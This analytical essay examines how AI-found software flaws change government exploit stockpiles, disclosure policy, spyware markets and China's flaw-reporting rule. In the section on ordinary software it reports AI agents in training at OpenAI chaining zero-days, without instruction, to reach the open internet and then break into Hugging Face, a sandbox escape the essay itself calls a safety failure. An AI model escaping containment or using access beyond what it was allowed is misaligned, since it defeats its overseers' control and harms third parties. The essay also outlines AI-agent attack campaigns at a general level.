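TechCrunch reported replies from people who work in security, and each of four concerns a different part of the model.

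Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, pointed to flaws that people find with AI and never report. These raise s, the share that agencies and their suppliers find, without raising f. Google's analysts have evidence that such flaws exist. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google caught attackers with a zero-day exploit they had developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication by exploiting a mistaken assumption in a program's login logic. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said there were probably many more AI-found zero-days than Google could trace.

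Kashfi's point weakens any argument based on public counts of flaws, because the public sees mostly what defenders find. But an agency searching in secret still cannot hold more flaws than exist. In the second scenario the hidden pool contains 100, so even an agency that found every flaw the moment a programmer made it would hold fewer than the 118 that the corrected formula gives for its stock before AI. Its stock could return to that level only if programmers made more mistakes or defenders worked more slowly.

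Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, raised the first of those possibilities. AI now writes a large share of new software, and that code has flaws, so g could rise. Companies can also produce far more code than before, as can people who have never learned to write it securely. But g has less effect than f, because doubling g doubles the stock, while doubling f cuts it to a quarter. With f at 1, programmers would have to introduce almost 48 times as many flaws to bring the stock back to 143. A company that checks its AI-written code with AI before release may not see g rise at all. Galperin's objection is therefore more convincing for hastily built applications than for the core of a phone's operating system.

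The security researcher Luna Tong expected a temporary glut of exploits. The model produces one if the agency gets good AI tools before defenders have raised f. If s rises to 0.3 one year before f rises to 1, and g stays at 100, the agency's stock under the corrected formula grows from 118 to about 243 during that year. Once defenders speed up, it falls to about 139 after one more year and 75 after two, and eventually settles at 23. The agency would therefore have more exploits than before AI arrived, or about as many, for more than two years, even though its stock eventually shrinks. Such a head start is plausible because an agency can use a flaw as soon as it has an exploit, whereas a maker has to write, test and distribute a patch.

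Katie Moussouris addressed the timing. Even if defenders reached an f of 1 overnight and the agency made no use of AI, its stock would fall only from 118 to about 50 after one year and 22 after two. Real makers cannot change that quickly. The number of open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported but maintainers had not yet patched roughly tripled between May and November 2026, so for many projects f is rising much more slowly than the rate of discovery. Green could be right about the direction but wrong about the date by several years.

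### Sparse and dense searching

These calculations treat finding flaws as drawing at random from a shared pool. How often two searchers find the same flaw depends on how thoroughly they search, as the researcher Chauvin explained in a post on the online forum LessWrong. Defenders and attackers mostly find different flaws when each finds only a small share of them, but their finds overlap heavily once both search thoroughly enough to find most of the flaws.

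Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws. If the maker and an agency each find 20 at random, they will have 0.4 in common on average, so the maker's patches will probably fix none of the agency's flaws. If each finds 900, they will share about 810, and the agency will have only about 90 left after the maker issues patches. When both find only a small fraction of the flaws, the maker can fix flaws for years without noticeably reducing the agency's stock. Rescorla's paper found no clear evidence that finding and fixing flaws had made software better, which is what we would expect if searches were finding only a small fraction of them.

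AI makes dense searching practical. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes a method used by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. A short script goes through a program's source files one at a time and asks a model to look for a flaw, starting from that file. The model's answers vary somewhat between runs, and each starting file leads it to search differently, so repeated runs gradually cover the whole program. The essay reports a success rate of almost 100% and says anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes.

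Chauvin expects AI to favour defence after a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027. He argues that Mythos has already found a large share of the severe flaws in the code it searched, so future models may find fewer new ones. But a community search found 18 more flaws in curl after the Mythos scan, which is a reason not to assume this too early. Most of curl's remaining flaws seem minor, however, and an agency needs flaws that give it control.

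When many parties search the same software, an agency that finds a flaw with a widely available model should assume that the maker and several rivals can find it by spending a similar amount. Its advantage would come from using the flaw quickly, or from methods and models that others do not have. Flaws that only an exceptional team or an unreleased model can find would keep their value longest.

### Phones, ordinary software and devices without updates

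The value of f varies across software. Apple and Google maintain the two main phone operating systems, or platforms, with large security teams and automatic updates. Remote phone hacking depends heavily on flaws in these platforms, because a flaw in an ordinary app usually gives access only to that app's data. The lowest layers of a platform change less than the apps that run on it, so Apple and Google can remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, and can justify expensive protections such as memory tagging. Green's forecast is most plausible for these platforms.

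Agencies could respond by attacking popular messaging apps directly. A flaw in such an app might expose its messages without giving control of the phone. But this would probably work only for a while, because a few apps carry most private conversations and their makers can also afford to search them thoroughly for flaws.

Ordinary applications and server software, by contrast, come from thousands of companies and volunteer projects, many without a security team, and customers often decide for themselves when to install a patch. Green describes what happened at OpenAI in 2026, when AI agents in training and testing looked for a way onto the open internet. By late May they had found one through a chain of zero-days in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. They later chained two more zero-days to break into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did this without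 being instructed to, which is a serious safety failure. Their success also shows that AI could still find usable flaws in business software in mid-2026. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine, it didn't patch a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

On devices that no longer receive updates, f is effectively zero. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier's website, suggests that new software could become nearly free of flaws, while many old and connected devices cannot be updated. Defenders who use AI to find flaws may even make these devices easier to attack. A seven-year-old phone often shares code with the current model, so when the maker patches an old flaw in the new phone, anyone who studies the patch learns how to attack the old one, which stays vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

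Police have already benefited from slow updates, and one of Europe's most productive police hacking operations depended on a known flaw. The *august 23 2026 edition* of this week in security (2026) summarises a Computer Weekly investigation into how French agencies broke into EncroChat phones using Bad Binder, an Android exploit that NSO Group had earlier used to install Pegasus. The Linux kernel's developers had fixed the underlying flaw by early 2018, but the fix did not reach many Android phones. Google made the flaw public in October 2019, and the French were still collecting messages from EncroChat phones in the spring of 2020.

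| Type of product | New flaws (g) | Speed of repair (f) | Likely supply for agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current phones and major browsers | Falling if makers check code before release | High and rising | Few zero-days, each with a short life |
| Ordinary applications and servers | Rising where companies release AI-written code without checking it | Very uneven | Many zero-days and known flaws |
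| Devices without updates | None, because the software no longer changes | Close to zero | Growing until owners replace them |

### Attacks between the patch and the update

Skilled people used to need days or weeks to work out a flaw from its patch and write an exploit for it. AI can now do much of this in hours.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August 2026 a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote the exploits and obtained a list of targets. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of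 them schools, in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap model that anyone can download, so no AI company could have cut off access.

More capable attackers are adopting similar methods. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that Google had found state-backed groups and criminals using systems of several AI agents to move faster through the stages of an intrusion. According to Ezra and Zhang, when the PHP flaws leaked in October, Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded attempts to exploit them before the fix was available.

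An agency can also attack after a maker releases a patch but before the target installs it. If a maker patches hundreds of flaws in one month, an agency with good AI tools has hundreds of chances to build an exploit that works on any target who hasn't updated. That interval may last only days on a new iPhone with automatic updates, but months or years on a company's server. While makers clear their backlogs, there will be unusually many newly patched flaws to exploit, even as the supply of zero-days shrinks. An agency that wants to hack a particular person's phone may have to prepare in advance and attack within hours of a patch.

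This is a poor substitute for a stockpile because a careful spy or terrorist will probably update promptly, and security companies know what to look for once a patch is out.

### The next two years and after

Agencies and companies that sell hacking tools were still getting into phones in autumn 2026. In October Schneier relayed a 404 Media report that Magnet Forensics, which makes GrayKey, was exploiting a flaw in the iPhone's automatic reboot. The reboot puts a phone into a more secure state after 72 hours without use, making it harder for police to extract data from a phone that has sat in an evidence room. In August Apple had warned users that spyware might have targeted them, and *this week in security* called the number of users warned "unprecedented". Better detection and more attacks may both explain the number, but it is not evidence that spyware companies had run out of exploits.

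Over the next two years, a glut of exploits followed by a decline is more likely than a sudden loss. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, March 2026) quotes three prominent figures in US security, including Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant. They said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations were unprepared. Their forecast and Green's could both come true, although they sound contradictory and cover nearly the same period. Ordinary organisations could suffer more break-ins than ever while the latest phones become almost impossible to attack remotely.

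If the supply of exploits for those phones were running out, new and stronger AI models would find fewer serious flaws in code that older models had already searched, and the flaws they did find would be in recent code. Exploit chains would stop working sooner. Brokers would offer more for phone chains while prices for business software exploits stayed flat or fell. A rising price alone would be weak evidence, since it could also mean that more governments were buying.

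In the long run, even the best-maintained phone will have some usable flaws, because its maker will keep adding features and some mistakes will get past every check. The hidden pool in the model is g/f, which shrinks as f rises but never reaches zero. However, an agency loses the ability to keep those flaws for later. It would have to find several at nearly the same time, chain them together and use them within weeks or months, then start again. Larger agencies may manage that for a few important targets. Wider use of memory-safe languages and formal verification would also reduce g, and at some point a complete chain for a current phone might exist only occasionally.

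That point is probably much further off for other devices and systems. A target with the newest phone may also have an unpatched home router, an old laptop and an employer whose servers run neglected software. These may not contain the encrypted messages an investigator wants, but they may reveal passwords, documents or the target's movements. Agencies that now concentrate on phones would have good reason to try these systems first.

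## Should governments keep fewer flaws secret now that AI can find them?

For most flaws, the answer is yes. An agency that keeps a flaw secret now has less time to use it, and a foreign intelligence service or criminal group is more likely to find it too. The case for secrecy is strongest when an agency needs the flaw for a particular operation and will use it soon. Private companies now use AI to find flaws by the thousand, which creates another problem because the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) does not bind them.

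### How AI changes the decision

The VEP's board has always had to estimate the chance that someone else will find a flaw. That chance is rising partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unmonitored. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to find new flaws in real software.

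Defenders search faster too, so faster searching does not automatically make secrecy more dangerous. Suppose defenders find and fix a secret flaw at a yearly rate d, so it lasts 1/d years on average, and a hostile party finds it at a yearly rate a. The chance that the hostile party finds it first is a/(a+d). If it does, it can use the flaw for another 1/d years on average. Over many flaws, the hostile party therefore knows about them for a fraction a/(a+d) of their combined lifetime.

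Let v be the flaw's yearly value to the agency, and l the yearly harm to the public while a hostile party has it. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if v is greater than l × a/(a+d). The table uses the average life of 6.9 years that RAND measured before AI. The other numbers are invented.

| Scenario | a | d | Average life of the flaw | Share of that life in which a hostile party also knows it |
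|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.05 | 0.145 | 6.9 years | 26% |
| AI makes both sides seven times faster | 0.35 | 1 | 1 year | 26% |
| AI helps attackers, but repair stays slow | 0.35 | 0.145 | 6.9 years | 71% |

If AI helps both sides equally, the balance of benefit and harm in any given year stays the same. But the agency gets only one year of use, and it still has to pay for the exploit and risk its theft. A current iPhone is closest to this case. If repair stays slow, as with many routers and neglected business programs, a hostile party knows the flaw for almost five years on average, so secrecy is much harder to defend. The model assumes that hostile attacks never alert defenders, but they often do, which would shorten those five years.

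AI also makes disclosure riskier. If an agency reports a flaw in server software that hospitals use, criminals may now use AI to attack within hours of the patch's release, before hospitals install it. But keeping the flaw secret mostly postpones this danger, and avoids it only if hospitals replace the software before its maker patches the flaw.

Faster updates would reduce the risk directly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has shortened the patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies, citing automated AI attacks, according to Risky Business, a security news service. Its order gives priority to flaws that attackers are already using, that are easy to exploit and automate, and that give broad access to a system. The order does not bind hospitals, local governments or private companies, which face the same growing number of updates. Microsoft's monthly release grew from 137 fixes in May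 (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft May 2026 Patch Tuesday*) to 622 in July (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*).

The number of flaws is also a problem for the VEP. Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* that by late May 2026 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. If the NSA found that many in a year and submitted them all, the VEP's secretariat would have to send out about 92 every working day. Since the other agencies have five working days to respond, each would have about 460 flaws under review at any time. Their staff could not examine each one closely and would have to rely on the NSA's recommendations or on fixed rules.

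### Moving beyond case-by-case review

Healey and Daniel argue that the US must change how it decides which flaws to keep for hacking operations, because AI will soon find so many of them. Daniel knows the process from his time in the Obama White House, and Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, has studied it for a decade. Their article describes hacking as something most governments do to counter threats, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries, and they do not object to it in principle.

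Healey (2026) had described the danger two months earlier in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. He recalls working at an investment bank in January 2003, when a worm called SQL Slammer crippled internet traffic around the world. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched the flaw. He expects AI to bring back, at least for a while, a period when most incidents come from widespread flaws rather than from intrusions that rely on deception. In such a period, an agency that keeps secret a flaw in common software risks an attack on everyone who uses it.

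Healey has also long doubted the board's judgement. After the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA tools in 2016, he concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" the flaws it held in network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. He thought the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw it used on the San Bernardino iPhone.

Three research organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment, want governments to keep flaws for less time, review them more often and give the private sector a say, according to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update to the VEP. It separately proposes that records of flaws show how easily attackers could combine each flaw with others. With that information, a board could consider the danger of a whole collection of flaws, which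 the published criteria do not require.

A yearly review makes little sense if flaws last only a year on average, because defenders will have fixed about 63% of them by the first review. If reviews took place every three months, defenders would have fixed about 22% by the first one.

A strict time limit would hurt agencies less than it once would have. Suppose the government had to disclose every flaw within six months of finding it. When flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, this rule would have cut an agency's average period of use by 93%, to less than six months. If flaws last a year on average, it would cut that period by 61%, from 12 months to 4.7. That is still a serious loss, particularly for an intelligence service that spends months getting close to a target before it can use an exploit. The board could allow extensions for named operations, but the limit would have little effect unless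 the board refused some requests.

Fixed rules could also reduce the number of cases the board reviews. For instance, an agency could automatically report every flaw unless it had a specific use for that flaw. The board would then review only the flaws an agency wanted to keep, probably a small fraction of what AI finds. Agencies would lose the flaws they hold in case a future target uses the product.

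Another rule could require disclosure of any flaw that lets an attack spread from machine to machine without a user's help. It would have covered the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so the NSA would have lost one of its most productive tools, and Microsoft could have patched Windows years before WannaCry. The rule is crude because it ignores the value of a particular operation, but officials can apply it to thousands of flaws and inspectors can check whether they did.

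None of these rules would help much if the reports only added to a maintainer's long backlog of unpatched flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw secret for months could use that time to write and test a fix, then send it with the report.

### The case for guarding scarce exploits

In 2016 Dave Aitel, who had worked for the NSA, and Matt Tait, who had worked for GCHQ, argued that governments must stockpile flaws. Fortune (2016) summarised their reasoning that as the world adopts end-to-end encryption, agencies have no recourse except to hack their targets, and they need flaws to do it. Aitel and Tait warned that without heavy investment, US intelligence would "start to run into quicksand around the world".

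AI strengthens this argument in one respect. When exploits were plentiful, an agency that disclosed a flaw could usually replace it. If an exploit chain for the latest iPhone becomes rare, disclosing one of its flaws could cut off the agency's access to a target for months. The target may be a group planning an attack, and the agency may have no informant inside it.

The Atlantic Council has proposed that the US government invest more in the supply of exploits, partly to counter China. It wants the government to sponsor a vulnerability broker inside a federally funded research centre, which would make exploits easier for agencies to buy. It also recommends larger budgets and more research on building exploit chains automatically.

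But scarcity is a much stronger reason to use exploits quickly and on important targets than to build up a large stockpile, because the same searches that make exploits scarce also shorten how long they work. If a flaw lasts a seventh as long, it must be worth seven times as much per year to provide the same total value. An exploit chain that works on a terrorist's phone today may be worth that much, but a flaw that an agency keeps because it might be useful in three years is unlikely to be.

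Guarding exploits more closely could prevent thefts like the one at Trenchant, but it can't stop an outsider from finding the same flaw independently. A government-sponsored broker might have stronger security than a private supplier, though a thief who broke into it could take exploits meant for many agencies.

When everyone searches thoroughly for flaws, rivalry with China gives the US a reason to disclose them as well as a reason to keep them secret. The US and a rival will then hold many of the same flaws, so the US can destroy much of the rival's collection by disclosing its own. Disclosure then hinders foreign hackers and protects users. The Atlantic Council itself suggests "burning" malicious actors' capabilities, which means exposing them so that they stop working.

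It also recommends funding research on known flaws through US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm. An agency that can quickly exploit patched flaws loses less by disclosing a flaw, since it can still use it against targets who are slow to update. This would help least against a careful target with a new phone, and in that case keeping a flaw secret for a short, well-guarded period can still be worth the risks.

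### AI companies as finders outside the VEP

The VEP charter covers flaws that federal agencies and their contractors discover. An AI company that finds a flaw independently has no duty to submit it, and neither does a customer who finds one with the company's model. Yet Anthropic's backlog of about 28,000 unreviewed findings is far larger than the set of just over 200 flaws that RAND studied. Many of the findings are minor and some will be false alarms, but a thief who copied the list could learn of real flaws before the people who could fix them.

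Anthropic does not need those flaws for hacking operations, so it lacks an agency's main reason to keep them secret. It still makes decisions like those of an equities board, such as which findings to check, whom to tell, and how fast to send reports. It also decided who could search with Mythos before everyone else, and no foreign ministry, consumer group or small manufacturer had a vote. According to a May 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, the company gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and others, along with about 40 more organisations that maintain critical software. Software makers without access had to wait or use weaker models.

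Commercial interests can affect such choices. A company that sells security products gains publicity from finding many serious flaws, and it may put its customers first. But it also has a strong reason to report flaws, because customers would stop trusting it if they learned it had kept one secret for a government. An agency works in secret, so it faces much less of that pressure.

The NSA was already using Mythos in April 2026, even though the US government had blacklisted Anthropic, according to the notes for the Risky Business podcast episode *Vercel gets owned, Mozilla dumps hundreds of Mythos bugs*. If NSA staff use Mythos to find a new flaw, the charter applies as it does to any other. But Anthropic or one of its partners may find the same flaw with the same model and report it, so the NSA cannot expect to keep it secret for long.

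On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA, the Treasury and CISA will run a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The results will set a threshold above which the government places a model in a special category. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to license models or require approval before release. *Policy Pulse* objected that the order sets out how to benchmark machine-found flaws but not how defenders will learn about them.

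That omission matters because a realistic test of hacking ability may turn up real flaws. The VEP should cover any flaw a government tester finds, but if the company finds one while preparing for the test and mentions it to the NSA, the agency learns of it before the software's maker does. A simple safeguard would be to require companies to tell the maker no later than they tell the government.

Melissa Hathaway, who advised Presidents Bush and Obama on cybersecurity, wants governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams to coordinate disclosure. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of her article, in which she also calls for sustained investment in automated repair before adversaries exploit the flaws. A reader of Schneier's blog noted that Hathaway gives defenders 12 to 24 months but does not explain how she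 got that figure. Her call for investment in repair does not depend on the exact figure, since maintainers are already falling behind.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers. It is meant to centralize the work of finding and fixing flaws, according to Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

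Such a clearinghouse could save maintainers work by merging reports when several AI companies describe the same flaw in different words. It could also tell a hospital which of several hundred patches to install first. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme might help organisations prioritise their patching.

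The sceptics have the better evidence on repair. Open-source projects lack people to check reports and write patches, and a central list of flaws doesn't supply them. Gold Eagle would help these projects more if it also provided money or engineers.

A clearinghouse's list of unpatched flaws would also be useful to any agency that hacks, and even two weeks of early access could be enough to attack a target. Makers and researchers may hold back reports if they suspect the NSA will use them. The government could reduce that suspicion by barring intelligence agencies from using anything in the clearinghouse until a patch is available, and by letting an outside inspector check the access records. Agencies could still use flaws they had found independently, though they would need records to prove it.

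### Private companies that hack for the government

In August 2026 a presidential memo created another group of potential exploit users by directing the Department of Homeland Security to set up a programme in which private companies hack cybercrime organisations on the government's behalf. Under the terms described in Risky Business' *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops*, the department and the Justice Department each appoint a co-director, and both must approve every operation in writing. Companies need secure facilities, vetted staff and a $1 million deposit to cover damage from a botched operation, and they may use subcontractors. The memo gave the department 60 days, until about 11 October, to get the programme running.

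The government will not approve an operation that risks loss of life. If a company unintentionally disrupts an uninvolved US system outside the target list, it must stop all its operations and notify the government. Targets can include people and equipment in the US if they are part of large cybercrime operations.

Critics doubted that the government would always identify the right targets. Others warned that contractors could be sued by innocent victims or prosecuted abroad. Jamie MacColl, a British security researcher, expected a contractor to wreck a European police force's long investigation of a ransomware gang. The memo requires coordination with other US agencies but does not mention foreign partners.

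The programme could make secret flaws harder to control. The VEP charter covers government contractors, so a company that discovers a zero-day during an assigned operation should have to submit it for review. But a company may use exploits it already owns and sell the government only the result of an attack. The FBI's purchase of access to the San Bernardino iPhone left a similar gap. The guidance Risky Business listed includes no rule on disclosing flaws. Homeland Security could add one to the contracts, for example by requiring companies to declare every zero-day they use and submit it for review afterwards.

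Many operations against criminals may not need zero-days. Criminals run unpatched servers and reuse passwords, and AI makes it easier to exploit known flaws. If the programme limited contractors to known flaws unless the government approved an exception, it could pursue ransomware gangs without creating much new demand for zero-days.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, a dispute over secrecy extended to the mathematics of encryption. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

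The companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A cryptographic weakness can be real without letting anyone read a message. Suppose a new method cuts the number of steps needed to break a cipher from 2^128 to 2^120. The attack is 256 times faster, but a billion computers that each perform a billion steps a second would still need about 42 billion years. Cryptographers would worry anyway, because someone might improve the method further.

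Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, responded in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

One historical case supports her view. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful code-breaking method, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, found it independently and published it around 1990. In the meantime, designers unaware of the method had produced ciphers it could break, including the Japanese cipher FEAL. The secret lasted about 16 years, at a time when few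 people outside governments studied cryptography. Now that several companies and countries run capable AI models, a similar secret would probably last a much shorter time.

The NSA's request resembles an equities decision because the agency both breaks codes and helps protect American communications. A weakness that could help it read foreign messages could also expose American banks and officials. The government has to estimate how soon a rival will find the weakness, as it would for a flaw in a phone. The agency may also have had a purely defensive reason, since early publication could help attackers before a replacement is ready.

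But the VEP offers little guidance here. Its board decides what to do with flaws the government already knows about, whereas the NSA asked private companies to stop looking for new ones. A pause would also keep the companies from finding flaws they could help repair. The NSA can make such a request without a vote by other departments, though the companies were reportedly free to refuse this one.

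A weakness in a cipher also takes much longer to repair than a flaw in one company's software. Apple can patch its own software within days, but no single company can fix a cipher that thousands of products use. Cryptographers have to agree on a replacement, and every maker has to adopt it. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for ciphers that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first standards for them in 2024. Careful disclosure might therefore mean telling standards bodies and major software makers in confidence, announcing that the weakness exists, and setting a later date for publishing the full method.

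Even a perfect replacement would not protect old messages, because an intelligence service can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later if it learns of a weakness. An ordinary patch, by contrast, stops future break-ins through the flaw it fixes. Each month of delay adds to the traffic that a rival could eventually read, so the NSA would have to show that a pause allowed time for repair and did not merely extend its own access.

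## Which states and agencies would lose access first?

States that rent commercial spyware would probably lose remote access to fully updated phones first. Many of them employ nobody who can replace a broken exploit, and they depend on a few suppliers. Large intelligence agencies would keep that access longest because they can find new flaws themselves. Local police would lose access more gradually because the seized phones they hold offline do not receive patches.

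### Four kinds of dependence on flaws

| User | Typical targets | Flaws it relies on | What it could fall back on | How soon fixes would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large intelligence agency | Foreign officials, military networks, armed groups | Its own and purchased zero-days, flaws in routers and servers | Other devices, bulk collection, informants, allies | Slowly, because it can build replacements |
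| National police | Suspects in terrorism and organised crime | Purchased or borrowed exploits, known flaws | Seized phones, cloud data, undercover officers | Within months for remote hacking |
| Local police | Phones in evidence | Flaws that unlocking tools exploit | Passcodes, cloud warrants, ordinary detective work | Gradually, as suspects update or replace their phones |
| State that rents spyware | Dissidents, journalists, political rivals, criminals | The supplier's exploit chains | Fake login pages, seized phones, local telephone companies | Within days if the supplier has no spare chain |

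When a software maker fixes a flaw, a large agency such as the NSA may lose an operation, but it still has the team that built the exploit. It can also attack a neglected router or laptop instead of a phone.

National police forces usually have a technical unit, but few have an exploit team on the NSA's scale. They can wait for a target to fall behind on updates, as French police in effect did with EncroChat, or ask an intelligence service for help. The service may refuse if a trial could expose its exploit. New legal powers do not solve this problem. In August 2026 the German cabinet approved a draft law that would give the country's intelligence agencies wider hacking powers, Risky Business reported. The agencies would still need a working exploit to use those powers against a phone.

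Local police depend on companies such as Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, whose tools serve many forces. If Apple fixes the flaw a tool relies on, every force using it loses access to iPhones that received the fix before officers seized them. Phones already in police storage stay vulnerable, and some older phones will remain so permanently. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones up to the iPhone X. Apple cannot patch it on phones it has sold because that code is fixed in the chip, though the passcode still protects much of the data.

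### Why one repair can affect many spyware customers

A spyware company spreads the cost of an exploit chain across its customers. This makes the service affordable, but each customer's access then depends on how careful the others are. Suppose a chain has a 5% chance each year of being exposed through any one customer's attacks. If 30 customers use it independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 79%. The phone maker's patch then stops the chain from working on updated phones for all 30.

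When Apple patched the three flaws used against Ahmed Mansoor, any other Pegasus customer using the same exploit chain would have lost it too. Nobody outside NSO Group knows how many customers lost it, or how quickly the company moved them to another chain. A supplier with spare chains can hide such a loss from its customers, but a smaller supplier may have no replacement to offer.

Targets can also protect themselves before a patch exists. Apple's Lockdown Mode switches off iPhone features that attackers often exploit, such as most types of message attachment. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, relayed evidence from TechCrunch, including data from Amnesty International, that nobody had found a successful bypass. One could still have gone undetected. Journalists and dissidents, who are frequent targets of rented spyware, are also the people most likely to turn the setting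 on.

The loss would matter most to governments that watch exiles. At home, police can detain a journalist and install spyware on the seized phone, as Serbian authorities did. They cannot easily do that to someone living in London or Toronto, so they need a remote exploit or have to trick the target.

### Can AI rescue the weaker suppliers?

The Atlantic Council expects AI to strengthen the spyware industry. It argues that the market had been limited because only a handful of suppliers had the talent to find flaws, particularly in iPhones. AI can now help at every stage, from scanning code to choosing how to break in. A moderately skilled company could therefore build tools it could not build before, and new companies could enter with less money.

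Lower costs would also weaken sanctions, since a supplier that spends less on development needs fewer sales to stay in business. The Atlantic Council adds that some governments may build their own spyware instead of renting it. It cites the Coruna and DarkSword iPhone kits as evidence that advanced exploits have already spread beyond the traditional suppliers.

The argument is convincing about the number of suppliers but less convincing about access to the newest phones. AI also makes it easier for Apple to search for flaws, and a small company using a widely available model will tend to find the same ones. Coruna and DarkSword show that existing exploits can spread, but they don't show that a weak company can build a new exploit chain.

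Such a company would have a better chance against old computers or cheap Android phones that get late updates. It could also use AI to turn patches into exploits. The market and the number of victims could therefore grow, even as fewer suppliers could break into a current iPhone. A new company that repeatedly produced zero-click chains for current iPhones would be strong evidence for the Atlantic Council's broader view.

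### China's 48-hour rule

China has a way to learn of software flaws that the US lacks. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The 48-hour rule is still in force, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code showing how to exploit it.

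*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces the reports from the industry ministry, which must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database meant to help defenders, but the organisations with access include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor connected to the hacking of the US health insurer Anthem.

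In December 2021 regulators enforced the rule against Alibaba Cloud, suspending a partnership with the company because it had failed to report a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that researchers must also report flaws they find in other organisations' code.

The MSS also gets flaws from its own database, which does not depend on the 48-hour rule and to which 151 cybersecurity companies contribute. Cary and Del Rosso found that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and contribute at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They conclude that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws for use in hacking.

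The evidence that Chinese spies benefit from the 48-hour rule is circumstantial. Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rule, but it had less than a year of data. Evidence from before the rule is stronger. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the MSS was delaying publication of critical flaws so that hackers could use them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that hackers had used an iPhone exploit from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, against Uyghurs before Apple fixed it. Given this history, the MSS is unlikely to ignore the reports it now receives.

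AI could make the rule more valuable by relieving a shortage of talent. Chinese discovery of flaws had depended on "a handful" of researchers, according to a study by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich that Lawfare described. In spring 2026 the Chinese security company 360 said its AI system had helped it find close to 1,000 flaws, more than 50 of them high-severity. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* noted that Microsoft credits one of the Windows flaws 360 claimed to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, which casts doubt on 360's account. Benincasa thought the system was significant but not yet a match for Mythos.

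According to OODA Loop, a security analysis site, the company 360 later raised its total to more than 3,400 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had validated over 100. Most of the findings may have been minor or false, or the authorities may be unable to check them fast enough. Either way, China can probably use far fewer flaws than the company advertises.

The rule also covers flaws that makers find in their own products. Suppose a company that sells in China finds 1,000 flaws a year, reports each one two days after finding it and patches it 12 days later. At any moment the ministry would know of about 33 unpatched flaws. If AI raises the total to 10,000 a year and the backlog delays each patch until 60 days after discovery, the ministry would know of almost 1,600. A foreign company that uses AI to protect its customers could give the Chinese state a much larger list of ways to attack those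 customers. It is unclear from public evidence how fully foreign companies comply.

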